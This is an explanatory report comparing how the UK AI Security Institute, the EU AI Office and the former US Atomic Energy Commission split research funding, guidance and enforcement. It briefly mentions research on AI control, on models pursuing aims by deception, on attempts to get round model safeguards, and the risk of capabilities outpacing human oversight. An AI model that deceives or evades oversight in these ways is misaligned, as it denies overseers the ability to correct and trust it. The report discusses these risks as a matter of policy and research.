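# How regulators fund AI safety research, issue guidance and penalise harm

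## The three jobs and the reasons to combine or separate them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people through design faults or misuse, and companies often release them before anyone knows everything they can do. Governments try to reduce the harm in three ways. They pay for research into how AI systems fail and how to make them safer. They issue guidance, meaning official advice on how to meet a legal duty or act safely. And they penalise companies that cause harm or break rules. Some countries give two or all three jobs to one agency, while others keep them apart. The choice affects how much the people doing each job know, whether companies listen to them, and how independent of the industry they can stay.

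### Who does which job

A research funder gives grants to universities, nonprofits or companies. It can decide which questions get studied, but it has no authority over the firms whose products the researchers examine. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, but it usually can't punish anyone. Britain launched one in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. A standards body writes technical documents on how to build, test or manage a product. Some standards bodies are public, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and others are private or international.

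A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for companies, so a body that only funds research or tests models is not one. Regulators can usually send a company an information request, which is a formal, binding demand for documents or answers. Public prosecutors mostly work case by case, asking a judge to punish a company or order it to stop what it is doing. In the United States, so do the attorneys general, who are the chief law officers of the federal government and of each state.

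Governments created few of these bodies with AI in mind. As of June 2025, the United States had no federal law establishing broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The federal government relied mostly on agencies' existing powers, studies of whether agencies needed more, and voluntary commitments from companies.

### How far guidance binds

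Guidance is not binding in itself, but its force varies. The weakest forms are informal notes and statements of principle, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which 47 countries had adopted by May 2025. A company can ignore these without breaking the law. Voluntary frameworks and technical standards are more specific, and they can acquire legal force, for example when a customer writes a standard into a contract or a legislature writes it into a statute.

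A regulator's published reading of an existing law is formally advice, but it comes from the body that will decide whether to bring a case, so a sensible company takes it seriously. The strongest form of guidance is the code of practice, a detailed text that companies can sign and follow to show that they meet a broader legal duty. A company that declines to sign still has that duty and must show compliance some other way.

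*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws in five jurisdictions, separates "soft law", meaning voluntary guidelines and declarations, from "hard law", meaning binding rules that can cost a company money or force it to stop if it breaks them. Politicians use the phrase "AI regulation" for both, so people may mistake a voluntary promise for a legal protection and trust a product more than they should.

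### Forms of penalty

Penalties differ in who imposes them and in what they take from the company.

- An administrative fine comes from the regulator itself, and the company can appeal to a court.
- A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders a company to pay to the state, or that the company agrees to pay in a settlement, without a criminal conviction.
- An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
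- A recall or withdrawal makes a company repair a product, take it back or remove it from the market. For an online AI service, withdrawal can mean switching it off in one country.

The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has added a remedy suited to software, an order to delete models built on data that the company obtained or used unlawfully. In *Who you gonna call (and who's gonna call you)?*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals counted five such orders proposed between 2019 and 2023. It advised companies to fear these orders more than fines, because forced deletion can undo the core of a business, while a fine may be only a nuisance. Some offences also carry criminal charges, which regulators usually refer to prosecutors.

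### When a penalty deters

The standard economic account of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, which starts from the premise that no state can take obedience for granted, so every state spends money on preventing offences and catching offenders. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) developed the idea for laws in general, including economic regulation.

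Let G be what a firm gains by breaking a rule, p the probability that the regulator detects the breach and proves it, and F the penalty. With probability 1 − p the firm keeps G. With probability p it keeps G but pays F, which leaves it with G − F. (If the regulator also takes back the gain, that amount counts as part of F.) On average, then, breaking the rule brings in

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF.

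Obeying earns nothing extra, so a firm that cares only about its average return will obey when the probability of punishment times the penalty (pF) exceeds the gain from disobeying (G). Becker used utility instead of money, which allows for attitudes to risk. A firm that dislikes risk will obey at a somewhat lower penalty, and one that likes risk will need a higher one.

Suppose a company can save $20 million by releasing a model without the safety tests that the law requires. The regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding out and proving it, and the fine is $50 million. The expected penalty is $10 million, so the company gains by skipping the tests. The government can remove that gain by raising the fine above $100 million or by raising the chance of detection and proof above 40%. It can also make the tests cheaper. If publicly funded research and clear guidance cut their cost to $8 million,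 the existing fine would be enough. Of the three jobs, research and testing mostly raise the chance of catching a violation, guidance lowers the cost of complying, and the penal powers set the fine.

Raising F appears to be the cheapest of the three, because changing a number in a statute costs almost nothing, while inspectors need salaries. Stigler's main objection was that worse offences need larger penalties. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Similarly, if a company already faces the maximum fine for a late form, fines give it no further reason to avoid a dangerous release. Penalising companies that did nothing wrong also weakens the incentive to obey, because obedience then protects them less.

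Stigler was also sceptical of how agencies measure their own work. The Federal Trade Commission could report that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles, but nobody could tell from these counts whether that was too much enforcement or too little. The same caution applies to an AI regulator's count of its investigations.

The condition has limits, and it is hard to apply to AI in several respects. Stigler wanted penalties to rise with the gravity of the offence, which assumes that someone can measure it. With a new AI capability, it may take years to learn whether a skipped test would have revealed anything. The legislature then has to punish the skipping itself and guess at the harm, while the company has to guess at p.

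A company also cannot pay more than it has. If the invented company is worth $60 million, a one-in-five chance of detection makes its expected loss at most $12 million, which is less than the $20 million it saves. A fine large enough to deter it would be too large to collect. The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows, since a small firm may release a system whose failure costs the public billions. Compulsory insurance, licences and orders blocking release might work in that case, where financial penalties cannot.

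Many firms do not calculate in this way. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on John Braithwaite's years of interviews and observation in nursing homes, drug companies and coal mines. Executives who had lived through corporate scandals cared a great deal about reputation, even when the scandal had not seriously hurt profits. For-profit nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Managers told Braithwaite they did so because it was the law or because it was best for the residents. A corporation is also made up of many people, so an inspector may meet a cooperative manager one month and a hostile one the next.

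Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who had worked at the US price-control office during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These are one official's round numbers, but they suggest that the deterrence condition matters even for firms that never compare pF with G. When pF is less than G, compliance depends on goodwill, and most firms may lose that goodwill if they see others profit from cheating.

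### Beginning with advice

If some firms respond to threats and others to a sense of duty, a regulator that treats them all alike will handle one group badly. Relying only on persuasion invites exploitation by firms that care only about money. A regulator that always punishes, however, insults managers who were trying to do the right thing. It also teaches the industry to hunt for loopholes, and the state responds with ever more detailed rules. Constant punishment is also expensive, since a mining inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

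Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is responsive regulation, in which the regulator starts with advice, escalates to sanctions if the firm does not cooperate, and forgives once it does. Part of the argument comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. A good strategy when the game is repeated is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, retaliating at once, and cooperating again when the other side does. Braithwaite's fieldwork led to the same recommendation from a different view of motive, that some firms already mean well and a regulator that begins politely does not alienate them.

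Ayres and Braithwaite describe a regulator's measures as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion form the base, sanctions such as fines sit higher up, and the loss of a licence is near the top. The regulator uses each measure less often than the one below it. They argue that more severe sanctions at the top make enforcement gentler overall, because firms settle matters through advice and persuasion when they know how severely the regulator can punish them.

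A second pyramid covers styles of regulation, from self-regulation at the bottom to direct government command at the top. Enforced self-regulation sits between them. The firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm fails to.

The theory fits AI unevenly. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI. But tit-for-tat depends on the two sides meeting again. Scholz saw it as a strength that a regulator using the strategy loses only one round to a determined cheat. With a nursing home, one lost round means a bad few months before the next inspection, but the first serious breach with a powerful AI model could do damage that no later sanction repairs. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that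 the regulator will meet only once, and that fines fail with irrational firms, whose operations the state needs powers to shut down.

Another objection is political. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid became popular partly because it supported the professional autonomy that officials already wanted. Mascini argues that as the pyramid spread, scholars reduced the theory to its diagram and neglected the original book's wider questions about regulating capitalist economies.

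### Combining and separating

Responsive regulation supports having one agency both issue guidance and impose penalties, because firms take advice more seriously when the adviser can escalate. An agency that only advises lacks the penalties at the top of the enforcement pyramid, so firms that comply only when it is in their interest can ignore it.

Combining research with enforcement also helps, because an enforcer that has tested models itself knows which documents to request, which answers are evasive and which risks deserve a rule. Without that knowledge, it depends on the company's own account. In the United States, a single road-safety agency does all three jobs for vehicles.

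One reason to separate the jobs is that companies may be more candid with a testing body that cannot punish them. A company that shows an alarming test result to a body that can fine it may be handing over evidence against itself, so it has a reason to share less or run fewer tests. The resistance that Ayres and Braithwaite describe gives this some support, but it is a reaction to agencies that punish first, so it does not show that firms withhold information from every agency that holds sanctions in reserve. However, a testing body that cannot compel companies to do anything sees only what they choose to show it.

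The other reason is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen through bribery, but officials who meet the same company every month, rely on it for information and want the relationship to go well may also come to see problems as the company sees them. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the conditions that foster cooperation also foster capture. They proposed giving citizen groups a formal part in the process, so that somebody outside the relationship is watching. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* identifies a similar risk in AI policy, where obscure rules and uneven access to information can keep civil society from taking part. Capture is even more likely when the agency's own mission is to make the industry grow.

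Concern about candour is a reason to separate testing from punishment, while concern about capture is a reason to separate the regulation of an industry from its promotion and funding. Concern about capture is not a reason to stop a regulator from doing its own research.

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known separation of the second kind was in American nuclear power. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency founded in 1946, both to encourage the civilian use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The commission was supposed to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. According to *Our History*, by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a growing number of critics during the 1960s charged that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of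 plants were too weak. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two tasks belonged in different agencies.

The old commission spent far more on developing civilian reactors than on regulating them. In 1969 it received $239 million for both jobs, of which $9 million, or 3.8%, went to regulation. These figures come from the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report on the bill that became the law. By 1974 regulation's share had risen to 14%, or $54 million of $386 million. Funding for regulation had grown sixfold while the number of plants running, under construction or planned had a little more than doubled, from 104 to 247, so the commission was no longer simply underfunding its regulators.

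The committee still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished" and complained, among other things, that development took up so much of the commissioners' time that they left daily regulation to a subordinate director. A recent internal study had found the safeguards against theft of bomb-usable material from private companies "entirely inadequate".

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The act split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an energy research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

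The Senate committee wanted the new regulator to keep control over its safety research. Under the bill the Nixon administration first proposed, the regulator would have had to rely on the development agency's staff or outside contractors for safety studies, and the committee considered that separation incomplete. It added a research office and expected most of the old commission's 54 reactor safety research staff to move there. These staff managed research done by contractors, largely in government laboratories, and the committee wanted them to keep full access to the laboratories that went to the development agency. The change let the regulator choose its own research questions and judge the answers. Congress adopted the idea, and federal law still provides for an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC.

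Separation removed a conflict of interest, but it did not ensure that the regulator knew where the danger lay. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. The NRC put much greater emphasis on operator training, and on severe accidents that begin with small equipment failures, only after the accident.

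The separation has not proved permanent either. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump required White House review of the NRC's draft rules and fired one of its commissioners in 2025, and that Energy Department officials have joined a board that steers its reform. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* is more favourable to the reforms and finds real gains in efficiency, but it also warns against undermining the NRC's independence. The research office, though, is set to grow in the reorganisation. Under the plan published on the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* page in April 2026, it will continue to serve the whole agency and will also take over technical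 training.

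## The UK AI Security Institute: funding and testing without power to punish

Britain separates AI safety research from enforcement, whereas American law put the two in one body for nuclear power. The AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models and pays outside researchers to make AI safer. Penalties come from older regulators, each with its own field, such as data protection or online safety.

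### What the institute is

The government founded the institute in November 2023, the month Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website still listed it there in November 2026, although by then a larger business department also had "science" in its name. No statute defines the institute's duties, so ministers can change its name or remit without asking Parliament, as they did in 2025 when they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

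The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute "is not a regulator". It has no legal power to send a company an information request, fine it or delay a release. It does have expertise, with more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), two policy writers who largely admire the institute, credit it in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, is used by several other national institutes and by independent evaluators. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

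### Access by agreement

The institute relies on companies to let its staff test models before release. The staff measure what a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it, then report their findings to the company, which decides whether to change anything.

This arrangement broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason an American official gave Politico: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to a set of US organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two versions of GPT-6. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new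 AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. So some models apparently reached customers without the usual British test.

The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

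British ministers had once planned to make access compulsory. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an independent public body. In 2025 the government postponed the bill in favour of a broader one. When the Commons committee reported in November 2026, Britain still had no law on frontier AI, and the institute was still part of a ministry.

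The committee listed ten gaps in the British system, including no statutory power to see a model, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports, and no power to restrict or halt a release. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The last point seems the most serious, because the developer's view prevails if the institute judges a model dangerous and the developer disagrees.

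It is unclear how much a statute would have helped in September, because a legal right of access would work better against a reluctant company than against a foreign government. Parliament can set conditions for companies that sell in Britain, but the committee itself notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms beyond the UK's legal reach. If the US government tells a company to withhold a model and the UK government tells it to hand the model over, the company has to defy one of them or stay out of the British market.

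Companies have given the institute early access for three years without being compelled to. This is consistent with the argument that companies are more candid with a tester that cannot punish them, but it does not prove it, because they had other reasons to cooperate. For part of that time they had reason to expect a law if they refused, and they also received expert testing.

The government has so far responded to the committee mostly by making requests of companies. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read passages from the letter aloud at a hearing the next day, which is transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He called for rapid incident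 reports and for independent experts to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) shows that the government was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation. The institute is also to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, which would give it a larger part in writing guidance but still no penalties to enforce it.

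### The Alignment Project

The institute has more freedom as a funder, because a researcher who wants a grant has to accept its terms. Its largest programme is the Alignment Project. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The project mainly funds work on how to stop systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, which researchers call control, and on how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

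The project opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants of £50,000 to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital from private investors for start-ups. The credits matter because experiments on large models can cost more than a university department can pay. The first backers included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders and several philanthropies.

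Researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out two stages:

- Applicants first sent a short proposal, with up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it.
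- Those on the shortlist then spent four weeks improving the plan with a "research sponsor", a researcher from the institute, before a separate panel assessed the full application.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The published timetable allowed only a week between the first deadline and the shortlist, which is little time to review 800 proposals, even short ones.

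The government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, at the end of an AI summit in India. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports 60 projects in eight countries and a fund of over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. OpenAI had added £5.6 million, and Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders had also joined.

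The institute picked out three projects to show the range.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, so it should have few aims of its own to pursue by deception. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how far to trust it.

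In a second project, Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that give self-interested parties good incentives. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and studying what such a system should remember and what it should forget, a choice that designers of human institutions don't have.

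Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce capable models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their method makes the outcome follow a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training towards better-aligned solutions.

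All three are early-stage research, and no regulator will be able to use them next year to determine whether a given product is safe. It is also too soon to judge the results. Projects last one year by default and usually run between six and 24 months, so a one-year project that began when the government announced the awards would finish in February 2027. The institute pays grantees monthly in arrears against milestones and reviews a final report to see whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. It can use those checks to confirm that researchers did the work they promised, but finding out whether the work made any AI system safer will take longer and may not be possible from the grant reports.

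### The second round

In February 2026 the government and the AI Security Institute said that a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. The project's website now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but gives no reason.

The most likely explanation is that the first round used up the money. The February press release described £27 million as available to the fund, which suggested that some might be left for later. But the website says the first round awarded over £27 million, and OpenAI's announcement said its contribution would pay for more projects "in the current round". If this explanation is right, the new backers enlarged the first round, and a second would have needed more fundraising. The institute may also have changed its priorities.

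The institute expects to run further academic grant programmes, according to the same page, and it had two smaller ones before. Its first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, dealt with what happens when hospitals, banks or power grids come to rely on AI. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that it chose 20 projects from over 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, according to the institute's *Grants* page.

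Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and could be spread too thin. By their standard, it has already become one. The Alignment Project takes up staff time as well as money, since 101 shortlisted applicants each had an institute researcher to work with for a month. The argument for continuing is that the same researchers know which questions their tests cannot yet answer and can steer grants towards those questions.

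### Company money

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build or sell advanced AI, help fund the Alignment Project. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million. One objection is that companies should not fund research meant to keep companies like them in check. They might steer grants away from awkward questions, or the institute might be more lenient when testing a donor's models.

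The rules give some protection against steering. Reviewers work from published criteria, and the panel that assesses full applications is independent of the research sponsors. Those sponsors are institute staff who helped to write the proposals, so the panel's independence stops them from judging their own work but does not limit the companies' influence. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and that funders other than the government may attach different terms to their grants. A company could therefore favour research useful to it and decline to fund the rest without breaking any rule.

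OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only allows more projects that reviewers have already vetted to go ahead. The published timetable supports this, because applicants submitted their full proposals in October 2025, four months before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI probably had little chance to shape them. The timing does not support the same defence for Anthropic or Amazon, which joined at the launch.

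The advisory board also has potential conflicts of interest. Its members include Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024; and Bengio, whose nonprofit received a grant. The application guidance gives the advisory board no role in choosing grants, but the government's press release says the board leads the project. A published rule on when members must step aside would help, since there are few alignment experts and most have ties to a company or an applicant.

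The objection is weaker for the individual grants than for the institute as a whole. A theory of incentives or a new training method is no threat to OpenAI, which may well want to use it. A company would most like to prevent unfavourable tests of its own model, and the institute's staff do those tests. They already need the companies' goodwill to get access to the models. The institute now also relies on some of the same companies for part of its largest grant programme, so a test that angers one of them could lose it both access and support for its grants. Such dependence can lead to capture, although it is not evidence that the institute has softened any finding.

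The main counterargument is that public money alone would have funded less. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. Even the original £15 million was a large sum for what was then a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and Transformer's main backer, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

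But the shortage was partly the government's choice. Its November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is about 1% of that, so the government could afford to run the project without company money. If it prefers to share the cost, companies could pay into a common pool and give up the right to score applications. This would keep most of the money and remove the companies' clearest route for influence.

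### The regulators that can punish

Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five general principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles are not law, and each regulator considers them alongside the statutes it already enforces. The Financial Conduct Authority therefore deals with AI in banking, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices.

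These bodies combine guidance and punishment, as advocates of responsive regulation recommend. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, publishes detailed advice on AI and can also impose fines. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, for failing to properly assess the risks its chatbot posed to children and other users. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the office closed the case in May 2024 without a fine.

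The Information Commissioner's Office has found its penalties harder to enforce. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the internet, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the case was outside the office's jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling only in 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has used its powers over online services in a case involving the chatbot Grok.

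Regulators' weak point is AI expertise. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million, shared among many agencies, to help them build their knowledge of AI. The Alignment Project later gave out more than twice as much in one round. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the amount clearly insufficient and urged the next government to provide more. An agency without its own specialists can ask the institute for help, but the institute has no power to obtain the evidence an enforcement case would need.

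More money would not fill every gap, because sector regulators mostly deal with AI once somebody uses it in their sector, as when a bank uses a model for lending. A general-purpose model may have no regulator while its developer is still training it or running it only inside the company. Several of the ten gaps in the 2026 committee report concern that stage.

The government's closest legislative response is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that break the rules. It would also cover data centres and managed IT providers. In October 2026 ministers said they would consider using the bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, but had not settled the details. Unless ministers extend it to AI developers, a hospital could be fined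 for failing to report an attack by an AI agent, while the company that built the agent would have no general duty to tell the British government about the same behaviour in its own tests.

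## The European AI Office: writing the guidance and enforcing the law

The European Union's AI Office in Brussels does the jobs that Britain divides among separate bodies. It tells companies how to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to penalise the developers of the most capable models. It also pays for some research and testing.

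### Which body supervises what

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. It also has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

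A provider is a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most advanced models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyber-attacks or a loss of human control. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

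National authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the products that people use. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. This makes sense because the industry has a few dozen companies, most of them based outside Europe, and 27 authorities would otherwise ask the same firms the same questions.

The law defines the Office as a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, rather than as a separate agency. Every reference to the Office legally means the Commission, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. So the institution that would fine an American AI company also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European industry.

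### What the 2026 amendment moved and delayed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how supervision is divided. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Office gained its enforcement powers over models. The Office is now the only supervisor of an AI system when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. It is also the only supervisor of AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission already oversees under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

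The Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Office supervises the model. An employer that uses ChatGPT directly to sort applications also answers to the national authority, because the Office supervises users of a system only when they belong to the company that made it. National authorities supervise some systems even when one company makes both the system and the model, including those in critical infrastructure, regulated products, policing, banking and the courts.

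One reason for centralising this supervision was the cost of staff. A working paper of the Council of the European Union cites a Commission estimate that member states would have needed 117 full-time staff in total to do it themselves.

The Office has inspection powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order the company to preserve data, and the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day it refuses to comply. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The detailed procedure for these cases was still a draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing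 Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were postponed because technical standards and guidance were late and governments were slow to set up national authorities. Standards bodies write the standards, so the Commission was only partly responsible. Still, the delay shows that when regulators promise companies guidance before enforcement, late guidance delays penalties too.

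The same regulation that delayed other rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026.

### The Code of Practice

The main guidance for model providers is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. The experts ran four working groups and took comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, criticised these workshops as privileged access. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

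The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs this chapter writes its own safety framework, setting out how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that level. Before releasing a model, it sends the Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It also agrees to deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

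This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, except that the Office does not have to approve a framework before the company starts using it.

Signing a code does not protect a company from prosecution, and the Office can still find that it has broken the law. The preamble to the 2026 regulation describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

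Companies that sign the code mainly get gentler treatment. Under the Commission's guidelines, they can expect more trust, while companies that stay out can expect more information requests and have to explain themselves in more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The wording leaves open whether breaking a commitment could raise the fine, just as keeping one could lower it.

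Most of the large developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's X, whose AI business makes the chatbot Grok, accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

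### Guidelines, templates and the service desk

The Commission has also issued advisory guidelines on the banned practices and on who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. It has published the Office's template for the summary of training data, which providers must follow by law. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

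That press release, issued three days before the transparency rules began to apply, also lists the transparency guidelines as a draft. But companies whose systems were already on the market got until December to add machine-readable marks to generated content. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office is consulting until January 2027 on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need for assessing the effect on people's rights.

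The AI Act Service Desk is a Commission website for smaller questions, with answers to common queries and a searchable edition of the law. Employees of AI companies can confidentially report suspected violations to the Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how firms that build products on another company's model can complain about its provider. These firms may notice faults that the Office cannot see from documents, and they have a commercial reason to report them, but they may hesitate to accuse a company whose model they depend on.

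### From questions to fines

Four articles of the Act set out the Commission's powers over model providers, and the 2026 amendment left them unchanged. The articles roughly follow the order of the enforcement pyramid.

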